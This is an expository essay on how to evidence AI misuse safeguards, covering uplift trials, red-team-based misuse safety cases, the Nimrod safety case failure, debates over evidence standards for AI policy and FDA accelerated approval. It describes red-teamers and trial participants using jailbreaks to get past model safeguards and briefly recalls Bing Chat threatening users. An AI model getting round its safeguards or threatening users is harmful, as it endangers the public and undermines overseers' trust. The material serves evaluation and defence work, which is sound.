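The Active Site trial was a human uplift study, which measures how much better people do a task with AI than without it. Its participants used models whose safety classifiers, the filters that recognise and block dangerous exchanges, were switched off. The trial therefore estimated how much a model without classifiers helps novices, and gave no evidence on whether the classifiers work.

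Other uplift studies have the same limitation. Anthropic has run several trials in which people spent up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. This is a sensible way to find out how dangerous a model could be if its safeguards failed, which can help a company decide whether it needs safeguards but not which ones to choose.

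An uplift trial shows the most a safeguard can achieve by taking away the help a model gives attackers. If an unprotected model gives them no help, a safeguard can't reduce their success this way. If the model raises their success rate from 10% to 30%, a perfect safeguard would prevent that 20-percentage-point increase. To measure how much of the increase a real safeguard prevents, researchers also need a group that uses the protected model.

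### Designing the missing trial

A trial of a safeguard against misuse should have at least three groups: people without AI, people using a model with the safeguard, and people using the same model without it. Suppose all three groups attempt a difficult biology task, with these results.

| Arm | Share who succeed |
|---|---|
| No AI | 10% |
| AI with safeguards | 15% |
| AI without safeguards | 30% |

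The unprotected model adds 20 percentage points to the success rate. The safeguards prevent 15 of those points, or three-quarters of the added risk, leaving 5. A trial without the unprotected arm would show only the remaining 5 points, so researchers could not tell whether the safeguards had prevented anything. If the trial left out the no-AI arm instead, researchers would see the 15-point reduction but not how much added risk was left.

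The first step is to choose a task, which is difficult. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend using harmless tasks that require the same skills as the dangerous one, and checking that results on one predict results on the other. But a good filter for dangerous virology should let a harmless task through, so the trial would find no effect. Researchers could instead train a similar filter to block the harmless topic. This is safer, but the new filter may perform differently from the one that protects the public. Another option is to have vetted participants plan a dangerous task on paper under tight security.

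Next, the team recruits people who resemble the attackers it is worried about and pays them for success, so that they persist as a real attacker would. It measures their knowledge of biology and their skill with AI, groups them by ability, and randomly assigns the people in each group to the three arms. All three arms get the same internet access and similar screens. People with the protected model are allowed to reword their requests or use a jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards). If they weren't, the trial would test the safeguard only against people who give up at the first refusal.

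The team then uses the same model version throughout, blocks other AI tools and has experts grade the work without knowing who produced it. It should also count how often the safeguards refuse harmless requests, because those refusals are a drawback. A fourth arm could give participants the protected model plus any freely available open model. If they did as well as people with the unprotected model, the safeguard would mainly be moving attackers elsewhere, as metal detectors may have done with hijackers.

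The number of participants a trial needs depends on the claim. At the usual significance threshold, it needs about 160 people per arm for a 90% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 15% and 30%. Showing that a safeguard leaves almost no added risk takes far more people. Even if 10% of participants succeeded both with the protected model and without AI, the trial would need about 620 per arm to rule out a 5-point increase with the same power.

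No published trial of this size seems to have compared all three arms. The closest is a study in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). It divided 24 people with a scientific background but no biology experience into three groups of eight and asked them to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. One group had only internet search tools, and another also had a model without safeguards. The third group had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied a jailbreak written by an expert.

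Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The people with the unprotected model scored significantly higher than both other groups, while those with the protected model did about as well as those with only the internet. The jailbreak got some answers out of the model, but apparently not enough to improve the plans. This is encouraging evidence for the safeguards, because the test assumed an attacker already had a way past them.

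The study has serious limits. Anthropic tested its own product and does not say whether it assigned people at random. A study with eight people per group will usually detect only differences of about one and a half standard deviations or more, so this one could have missed substantial help from the protected model. Anthropic gave the protected group an extra day because of technical problems. The extra time makes the group's low scores more striking, but the problems may have held people back. Anthropic also cautions that other jailbreaks may preserve more of a model's ability.

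Small trials can also give different results when repeated. Vaccaro and colleagues list two Anthropic trials in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, some with help from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and some without AI. Those with Claude scored 2.1 times as high in one trial, a statistically significant difference, and 1.5 times as high in the other, where the difference was not significant.

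### Cost, speed and ethics

Laboratory trials are expensive, but their cost is in line with other AI research. METR reports that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for AI models). Staff time was the greater constraint, since four people spent more than a year on the trial. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap once a team has set up the laboratory and recruited participants. Trials run entirely on computers don't need a laboratory, but they leave out the manual skills that made Active Site's tasks so hard. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for instance, tested 57 novices on written questions and programming tasks.

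Speed is a bigger problem, because a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Companies launched four new frontier models while the Active Site trial was running. The METR researcher therefore proposes running trials about twice a year alongside quick tests of every model. If a trial revealed a danger, the company could strengthen its safeguards. This works only for releases that a company can reverse, and it can't take back a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) once it has published them.

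By the time results appear, newer models may have replaced the ones in the trial. Some findings last longer, such as the success rate of novices without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predicting each new model's uplift from its scores. Their table of public studies has nine entries, four of which give no figure for the effect, so there is little to base such predictions on so far. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who had worked on uplift trials and identified shared libraries of tasks as one way to make studies easier to repeat and compare.

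Another objection is that it is unethical to give people an unprotected model and ask them to attempt something dangerous. Researchers can avoid much of the danger, as Active Site did by using low-risk materials, having safety officers supervise participants, and getting outside boards to approve its plans. For safeguards already in public use, a company can add an extra safeguard to randomly chosen accounts and leave the others unchanged, so nobody loses protection. This tests only the extra safeguard, but that is often what the company needs to decide about.

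Some researchers doubt that large trials should be the priority. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for closely observing how different people work with AI to learn where uplift comes from. Such observation is useful for designing safeguards. For example, Active Site's records show that models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences, which helps explain why AI did not improve success at assembling DNA. But observation alone can't show how many of those people would have succeeded without AI, so researchers still need a comparison group.

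### When an effect is too obvious to need a trial

Nobody needs a randomised trial to know that parachutes save lives. Smith and Pell made this point in the *British Medical Journal* in 2003 with a mock systematic review that found no such trials. Some AI safety measures, such as withdrawing an image generator, have similarly obvious effects on what the system produces.

*When Are Randomised Trials Unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) proposed identifying treatments that don't need a randomised trial by comparing the size of their effect with the normal variation in the patient's condition. For example, a bead may be stuck in a child's nostril for hours, then pop out when a parent blows into the child's mouth. The paper suggested that bias is unlikely to explain a result when the treatment changes the rate of an outcome at least tenfold and chance would produce such a result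 less than 1% of the time.

Few safety measures have shown effects on that scale. A safeguard that appeared to cut harmful replies from 4% to 1% would fall well short, because other changes could plausibly explain much of a fourfold drop. A drop from 4% to 0.1% would be large enough. A company could then reasonably conclude without a trial that its filter blocks harmful replies, but not that fewer people come to harm.

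The outcome of a parachute jump is visible within minutes, and everyone knows what happens to people who fall without a parachute. Nobody knows as well what would-be attackers achieve with an unprotected model.

In 2018, Yeh, Valsdottir and colleagues ran a randomised parachute trial, partly as a joke. Their 23 volunteers jumped from aircraft parked on the ground, wearing either a parachute or an empty backpack, and parachutes made no difference to deaths or serious injuries. A trial of an AI safeguard could mislead in the same way if its organisers made the task so safe and simple that people could complete it without AI.

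## The case for structured safety arguments

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear power stations can't settle every safety question with a trial. It would be too dangerous to run randomly chosen reactors without backup cooling, and meltdowns are too rare to compare. Rushby, in *Architecture, Arguments, and Confidence*, points out that even ordinary testing can establish a software failure rate of only about one in a thousand, and that much lower rates are notoriously hard to show. One clean test result adds little when failures are that rare. Designers who need more confidence have to analyse the software in depth or build in redundancy, such as a second program that does the same job.

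In these industries, developers often combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. The UK defence ministry's standard, quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. British defence, nuclear and rail projects now need a safety case before a new system can enter service. Offshore oil companies have had to write them since the early 1990s, after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform.

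The main alternative to a safety case is a prescriptive standard, in which a regulator lists the tests and design features it requires. *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a NASA report, identifies the explicit argument as the main novelty of the safety case approach. A developer making a safety case must explain why the evidence shows that the system is safe, and can fit the explanation to an unusual system. This flexibility is attractive for AI because regulators don't yet know which detailed rules would make a frontier model safe.

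### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "novices cannot use this model to write a working computer virus". Evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as a test in which 50 novices tried and failed. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two, such as the reasons to think those novices were at least as capable as the criminals the developer is worried about. Developers usually start with a broad claim and divide it into narrower ones until they have evidence for each.

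A good safety case also records known doubts, which engineers call defeaters. For example, the volunteers may have given up sooner than a criminal would, or a newer version of the model may be more capable. The developer can answer a doubt with more evidence, narrow the claim, or record the doubt as unresolved. Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2026) wrote a case for a real system and found doubts about its reliability that were missing from their source documents. Writing the case cost very little compared with building the system. However, three of the four people who wrote it work for a company that specialises in such cases.

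The simplest safety case for an AI model is an inability case, in which the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause the harm. Once a model has dangerous abilities, the developer must instead argue that its safeguards keep the risk low, which is harder and calls for more kinds of evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and sorted the evidence into seven types. The examples below show what each type could look like for a filter that blocks requests about weapons.

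| Type of evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Empirical | Testers send harmful and harmless requests and count how many the filter blocks |
| Mechanistic | Researchers examine which parts of the filter's network respond to dangerous topics |
| Comparative | The new filter blocks at least as much as the old one |
| Expert-driven | Biologists judge whether the test requests cover what an attacker would need |
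| Formal methods | A mathematical proof shows that no reply can bypass the filter |
| Operational or field data | Logs and incident reports from real use |
| Model-based | A simulation estimates how risk would change if the filter stopped working |

A proof is very strong evidence, but only for a narrow property. It can show that every reply passes through a filter, but not that the filter recognises dangerous replies. Field data measure the outcome most directly, but developers can collect them only after release. Comparative evidence depends on the baseline, and Lee and colleagues note that AI developers often compare their systems with people or older software that nobody certified as safe.

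Combining several types of evidence helps most when they would not all be wrong for the same reason. If a filter test and a simulation use the same list of requests, a gap in that list undermines both.

Evidence about AI also goes out of date faster than evidence about aircraft. Aircraft software stays fixed after certification, and the same input produces the same output. AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and they keep changing the model afterward. A company that builds a product on another firm's model may not know when the model has changed. Lee and colleagues therefore want developers to update a safety case continually, with new evidence for each version.

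### From testers' effort to an estimate of risk

Companies already pay red teams to attack their safeguards, but they can't determine from the number of successful attacks whether they can release a model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could use such tests to estimate risk. Half of the paper's six authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as one possible approach.

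In the example, a hypothetical developer has a model that, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that the model with safeguards adds less expected harm than some threshold, which it could state in deaths or financial damage per year. The safeguards include refusal training, filters on requests and replies, identity checks, account bans, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and daily updates to fix those weaknesses.

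First, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. Red-team members then try to get answers, and the developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). This gives a curve for each red-team member, showing how many requests they had got the model to fulfill after a given time spent on getting past the safeguards.

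Banning testers would interrupt the test, so the developer tells them when they would have lost their accounts and adds a time penalty. A separate test determines how large the penalty should be. Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends them into a smooth trend.

The next step treats the safeguards as a delay. Suppose an attacker with the unprotected model has a 4% chance of success after six weeks of work. If getting the same answers from the protected model takes another six weeks, the attacker needs 12 weeks to reach the same 4% chance. In symbols, p_protected(t + E) = p_unprotected(t), where p is the chance of success, t is the time the attack would take with the unprotected model, and E is the time the safeguards add.

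Whether a delay matters depends on how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The developer asks experts to estimate this and averages the chance of success over patient and impatient attackers. The expected harm in a year is the number of attempts times the average chance of success times the damage from each success.

The table shows an example with invented numbers. In it, the safeguards double the time every attacker needs, and experts expect 10 attempts a year and $100 million of damage from each success.

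| Attacker gives up after | Share of attackers | Success without AI | Success with unprotected AI | Success with protected AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 50% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 30% | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| 24 weeks | 20% | 3% | 20% | 10% |
| **Average** | | **0.9%** | **8%** | **3.2%** |
| **Expected harm per year** | | **$9 million** | **$80 million** | **$32 million** |

In 1,000 attempts, 80 attackers would succeed with the unprotected model and 32 with the protected one. The safeguards make the other 48 run out of time or patience before they succeed. The protected model still adds $23 million a year in expected harm to the $9 million expected without AI. If the developer's threshold for added harm is $30 million a year, it can release the protected model.

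A three-arm trial would measure all three success rates directly. In the safety case, the developer measures only how long the safeguards delay skilled testers, and estimates the rest using models and expert judgement.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Choosing requests that represent an attack | Judged by experts |
| Time testers need to get answers | Measured |
| Time lost to account bans | Measured, then adjusted by experts for illegal methods that testers can't use |
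| Extending the testers' curves | Modelled |
| Chance of success without AI | Judged by experts |
| Chance of success with the unprotected model | Judged by experts, using tests of the model's abilities |
| Number of attempts, attackers' patience and damage per success | Judged by experts |
| Chance of success with the protected model | Modelled |
| Expected harm per year | Modelled |

The dollar figure therefore looks more precise than it is. If the experts estimate 20 attempts a year instead of 10, the added harm doubles to $46 million and the developer can't release the model, even though the test results are the same. Seven of the 20 items of evidence in the finished safety case are expert assessments. Experts' forecasts for the Active Site trial were poor, and nobody has checked their estimates of how many attackers there are or how long they persist.

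Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its six assumptions are false. They argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. For example, the testers can attempt the requests in any order, although a real attacker would need the answers in a particular sequence. The testers should also be better than the average novice at getting past safeguards. But too much caution is also a problem, because a developer that repeatedly overstates the risk is "crying wolf".

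Cautious values can't correct for every assumption. The model uses the same number of attempts with and without the AI, but an assistant that makes an attack look easier might lead more people to try. In the worked example, three extra attempts a year would raise the added harm from $23 million to about $33 million, which is over the threshold. Raising the estimate of attempts for both cases would not fully correct this, because it would also raise the expected harm without the AI, which the developer subtracts.

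The safeguards may also weaken after release, when far more people are looking for flaws. The developer in the example therefore keeps its red team working and promises to respond within a month if the estimated risk is heading for the threshold. It can strengthen the safeguards or restrict access to the model. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. In their simulation, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans.

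The one-month figure is arbitrary, as the paper acknowledges. A month would be much too long for harms that an attacker could cause in a few days or with a handful of requests, and the paper leaves those harms to future work. The paper also doesn't cover models with public weights.

Despite these weaknesses, the method helps a developer see which uncertainties matter. If a decision depends mainly on how often novices succeed without AI, a trial like Active Site's could replace an expert's guess with a measurement. More red-teaming won't help much if the decision depends on the number of attackers instead.

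### Arguments written to confirm a conclusion

A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to find its own safety case convincing. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, describes a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe and warns that making such an argument invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Hobbs (2015) reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have found it extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to write a safety case without this bias.

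The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during in-flight refuelling and reached a hot pipe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the danger came from decades-old design flaws.

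A defence ministry team and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft only the year before. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open", including the one that later caused the fire, and did not tell its customer how many remained open. The ministry's team then classed the fire hazard as tolerable. The Nimrod had flown for over 30 years, and most of those involved assumed it was "safe anyway", so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

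In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that British military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security. Consultants wrote long documents that few pilots or engineers ever saw, and minor hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones. Leveson also writes, in the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, that employees in what she calls a paperwork culture spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe, which leaves them little time to make it safe.

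Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when used properly, and he did not conclude that the ministry should give them up. He thought a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He recommended shorter documents, written within the armed forces with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that authors would ask what could go wrong instead of assuming safety. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) similarly advises authors to examine why a system may be unsafe, and to start while they can still change the design. By the time a system is finished, there is more pressure to show that it is safe.

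The Nimrod case is good evidence that a safety case can be badly flawed and still win approval, but weaker evidence of how often this happens, because it is a single example that became famous after a disaster. Haddon-Cave's view that a better safety case would have saved the aircraft is plausible, since inspectors could have seen how close the fuel was to the hot pipe. AI developers may not have such visible clues, so even a careful author could miss a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to test for.

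### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

Supporters of safety cases have little evidence that these cases reduce accidents. *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2017), written for NASA, examined the evidence for assurance cases, which include safety cases. It relied on published literature and on interviews with practitioners about their own experience. Habli and colleagues point out that the literature had very little systematic research.

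Rinehart and colleagues identified seven claims that practitioners make about the benefits of assurance cases, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information better, and make responsibilities clearer. Most of the claims concern the process of managing safety. The only one that might cover accidents is that assurance cases are "successful where suitable", which is too vague to test.

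The debate about offshore oil shows how hard it is to get better evidence on safety cases. Leveson wrote that some industries that use them, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replies that she gave no source and that North Sea data don't support her. He is not neutral, because he used to regulate North Sea platforms and helped develop the safety case system there.

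The North Sea figures Wilkinson cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after safety cases became compulsory, so they can't provide a before-and-after comparison. Major disasters are too rare to show a reliable trend, and minor injuries are a poor proxy because they don't rise and fall with the risk of a disaster. Even with better data, researchers would struggle to separate the effect of safety cases from everything else that changed after Piper Alpha. Wilkinson accepts that there have been few rigorous studies.

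He puts more weight on a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which covered the perceived benefits and drawbacks of the British system. It found good support for the view that safety cases help companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. Opinions were mixed on whether safety cases improved safety culture, and some companies doubted that they were worth the cost. These findings suggest a plausible way for safety cases to prevent accidents, but they are evidence about a proxy, and much of that evidence comes from people's impressions.

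Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases, say there is only weak evidence that safety cases are valuable. They add that most other safety activities have the same problem, and that weak evidence doesn't show that safety cases fail. They think safety cases should be compared with other ways of spending the same money, such as following detailed standards. They suggest a study that counts software-related safety events over five years in aviation software projects that use a safety case, a list of hazards or a conventional certification standard. The study would be expensive, and companies would have to share sensitive data.

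Detailed standards may work better where systems are alike and change slowly. Leveson used the American nuclear submarine fleet as a comparison. Wilkinson objects that the fleet has a single operator and only a few designs, whereas oil platforms differ widely. Frontier AI is similarly concentrated in a few developers, but its systems change quickly, so detailed rules would soon be out of date. This is a reason to try safety cases for AI, but it is not evidence that they will prevent harm.

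### What an independent challenger adds

Wilkinson accepts Leveson's point about confirmation bias, but argues that a skilled regulator can counter it by challenging the developer's case. In *The Next Accident Awaits*, a mailing-list discussion, Leveson (2014) replied that review won't solve the problem if engineers lack the methods to tell whether a system has met its safety goals. Both are partly right, because a careful reader could have seen much of what went wrong with the Nimrod safety case, but a reviewer of an AI safety case has no way to look up how many attackers there will be.

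The Nimrod also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. According to *The Nimrod Review*, QinetiQ signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of its reports. A challenger therefore needs the time and skill to examine the evidence, and the power to stop or delay approval. After the review, the British government created the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator for military flying.

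Checking procedures isn't enough either. Haddon-Cave recalled an earlier inquiry into a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, where witnesses said that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. A useful challenger starts from the opposite assumption to the developer's and looks for ways the system could be unsafe. British defence guidance from 2007 recommends more evidence and greater independence as a system and the problem it addresses become less familiar, and frontier AI is unfamiliar in both respects.

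For the misuse example, a challenger could write its own set of harmful requests and hire its own red team. The example already includes some protection against biased testing, because the testers earn bonuses for getting past the safeguards and own no shares in the developer. But the developer still chooses the testers and removes those who do much worse than the others. An outside team might think of approaches they missed. The challenger could also rehearse the emergency response to see whether the developer can restrict access within a month and whether its managers would agree to.

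The expert judgements need the same scrutiny. A challenger could ask a second group of experts for estimates without showing them the first group's answers, then rerun the model with both sets. The challenger can require the developer to show which plausible estimates would change the decision, even though it can't discover how many people will attempt an attack. In the worked example, the challenger would find that approval depends on the assistant attracting no more than two extra attackers a year.

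## How much evidence to require before acting

Trials take months, and safety cases often depend on estimates that nobody can check. Governments and companies therefore often have to decide whether to adopt a safety measure before anyone knows if it works. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks and how to reduce them arrives slowly. Acting too early can mean "entrenching ineffective interventions", while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

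The first edition, quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), warned that early measures might turn out to be "ineffective or unnecessary", which is milder than the 2026 wording, "ineffective or even harmful". Harmful measures make things worse rather than just wasting money, and entrenched measures stay in place after researchers have found that they don't work. Neither edition recommends how much evidence to require, a question two groups of AI researchers have argued about.

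### A high standard for committal rules

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* in response to the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI that the governor later vetoed. They argue that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", then "the evidence of the associated AI risks should meet a high evidentiary standard", because a major law could do more harm than good if lawmakers don't understand the risks it addresses.

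One proposal is for researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. The Active Site trial did this for novices in biology. The same proposal includes a blueprint that matches possible developments, such as a new capability or a proven harm, with policy responses. People who disagree about whether AI will soon enable large cyberattacks could still agree on what to do if it does.

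The article doesn't define "highly committal" or say how high the standard should be. The standard probably wouldn't apply to a public register of capable models, since the article suggests such a register might improve transparency. It also doesn't seem to require randomised trials. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, counts theory and simulations as possible sources of rigorous evidence, as long as the methods are transparent, replicable and sound.

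His later work puts more emphasis on producing evidence. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), he discussed a new paper by 20 scholars and said policy should speed up the production of evidence "to avoid being paralyzed" by the lack of it. He suggested that AI companies disclose more about how they reduce risks and let outsiders test models before release. He also wanted legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith.

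### Rules that produce the evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that a high standard of evidence favours action on harms that are easy to measure. For example, developers can fairly easily find openly hostile statements about a social group and train a model not to make them. The same model may still describe different groups in subtly biased ways, which is much harder to study. A regulator who insisted on strong evidence before acting would tend to neglect the subtler bias.

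Harms that have never happened are also easier to overlook. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it exploded in 1986, and according to Casper and colleagues, that record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings.

They also argue that waiting won't necessarily produce better evidence, because companies control much of it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers commonly warn companies against putting dangers in writing, since the documents could help someone sue the company.

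Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act without "reasonably positive evidence". The history of tobacco shows that an industry can use uncertainty to protect itself, but not that everyone who asks for evidence is doing so. The example is also selective, because it leaves out warnings that turned out to be wrong. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) largely agrees with Casper and colleagues but notes that some leading figures in AI openly discuss the risks of what their companies are building.

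Casper and colleagues also criticise the 2024 article for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies. This is a reason to examine the article's argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Their own proposal separates substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these can supply the missing information. They list 15 such rules, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

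This argument is convincing for rules that impose little burden and produce information that regulators will use. But Casper and colleagues offer no evidence that their 15 rules meet both conditions, and they call the burden of registration "practically negligible" without measuring it. Required documents can also be useless, as the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft was. Casper and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest letting courts compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors.

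### Where they agree, and what both leave out

The two groups agree on a lot. Both want more transparency, outside testing and incident reporting, and both accept that weak evidence can be a reason to hold back on strict rules. Bommasani told Stanford HAI that people have used the desire for evidence to obstruct regulation. In his article on scientific consensus, he cites work by Casper when he warns that the AI industry has an interest in shaping policy.

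Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Bommasani and colleagues object that no solid evidence supports the chosen thresholds. Casper and colleagues agree that computing power is a poor proxy for risk, but they think it is good enough for a registration rule, because a mistake would mainly mean that some companies fill in unnecessary forms. They would want a careful cost-benefit analysis before using such a threshold to ban a model.

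Both groups write mainly about evidence that a risk exists, which is different from evidence that a measure reduces it. Deepfakes, for example, are a well-documented problem, but it is unclear how much labels help. A government that required strong evidence only of the risk could pass a law that does nothing to reduce it.

A measure can also work as designed even when the risk is small or absent. A filter could block every request for help with a biological weapon without preventing any attacks, if none of the people asking could have carried one out.

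### What a delay costs

Suppose a safety measure costs $10 million and is equally likely to prevent $30 million in losses or none. A government that adopts it now gains $20 million if the measure works and loses $10 million if it doesn't, for an average gain of $5 million.

Alternatively, the government could pay $2 million for a trial that reveals whether the measure works, and adopt it only if it does. It would gain $20 million half the time and nothing the other half, so the average gain after paying for the trial is $8 million. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the delay itself costs less than $3 million.

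Longer delays cost more. Suppose the measure's costs and benefits are spread evenly over ten years. Each year of use costs $1 million and, if the measure works, prevents $3 million in losses. Each year of waiting costs $2 million if the measure works and nothing if it doesn't, or $1 million on average. Waiting for the trial is better than adopting the measure untested if the trial takes less than three years.

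The trial also has to be reliable. If its result were wrong one time in five, the government would sometimes reject a useful measure and sometimes adopt a useless one. The average gain would fall to $5 million even without any delay, which is no better than skipping the trial. A very small trial, such as Anthropic's with eight people per group, could easily be less reliable than that.

When no trial is possible, the evidence needed depends on the stakes. The measure in the example is worth adopting if it has more than a one-in-three chance of working. If it could prevent losses of $1 billion, anything above a 1% chance would be enough. This is a good argument against requiring proof before acting on very large risks. But the same calculation can justify almost any measure if someone imagines a large enough disaster, so estimates of the loss and of the chance of preventing it both need evidence.

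The government can also adopt the measure while testing it, then drop it if it fails. The table compares average gains for a one-year trial when the measure's benefits are spread over ten years. It assumes the trial needs only a small comparison group, so nearly everyone gets the measure.

| | Cost spread over ten years | Whole cost paid at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now without a trial | $5 million | $5 million |
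| Wait a year for the trial | $7 million | $6.5 million |
| Adopt now and run the trial | $7.5 million | $3 million |

When the cost is spread over time, the best choice is to adopt the measure during the trial. If the measure fails, the government wastes $1 million, but if it works, the government gains a net benefit of $2 million that it would otherwise miss. When the government pays the whole cost at the start, adopting during the trial is the worst choice, because the trial costs $2 million and its result comes too late to save any money.

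### Accelerated approval for drugs

For more than 30 years, drug regulators have approved some drugs before confirming that they benefit patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced accelerated approval in response to the AIDS crisis, when lengthy trials were delaying access to new treatments. As *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) describes, a company can sell a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a proxy that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit to patients. For example, a cancer drug may shrink tumours before anyone knows whether it helps people live longer. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial doesn't show a benefit.

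Medical researchers call such a proxy a surrogate endpoint. A surrogate is reliable only if the change a treatment makes to it predicts the change the treatment makes to patients' health. It isn't enough that patients with better scores tend to live longer. LDL cholesterol meets this standard for heart disease, so the FDA accepts it even for ordinary approval. No proxy in AI safety seems to have comparable support. Nobody has shown, for instance, that raising a model's refusal rate on test prompts reliably reduces crime.

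Accelerated approval gave patients early access to some very effective drugs, including the leukaemia drug imatinib and treatments for HIV. The FDA granted it 278 times between 1992 and 2021. Half of these became full approvals, after a median of 3.2 years.

The benefits of early access to cancer drugs have been very uneven. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) examined 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020, and estimated their effects on people covered by Medicare, the US health insurance programme for those aged 65 and over. Early access added about 76,000 years of life, and three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of the gain. Only 45% of the patients received a drug for a use in which it had been shown to extend life, and 17% received one for a use that later lost its approval. Medicare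 spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained.

These estimates come from a model and don't count improvements in quality of life. Still, they suggest that a policy of acting early can bring large benefits even when most individual decisions bring little or none. The same could be true of AI safety measures, but only if someone finds and removes the ones that fail.

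### Late and weak confirmation

Confirmatory trials for drugs granted accelerated approval have often been slow. The US health department's inspector general reviewed 278 such approvals and found that 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials (HHS OIG, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*). Of these, 35 had missed their original completion date, four of them by five to nearly 12 years.

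Ineffective drugs can stay on sale during these delays. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* looked at 23 withdrawn FDA approvals that had relied on trials without a comparison group. The approvals lasted five years on average, and the longest lasted more than ten.

Some drugs have also received full approval without good evidence of a benefit. A study of 46 cancer drugs, described by the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2024), found that 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials after more than five years. Yet the FDA had given full approval to 63%, so at least nine drugs received it without such a result. According to *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, more than half of full approvals that follow accelerated approval of cancer drugs again rely on surrogates rather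 than direct evidence of clinical benefit, even after a confirmatory trial.

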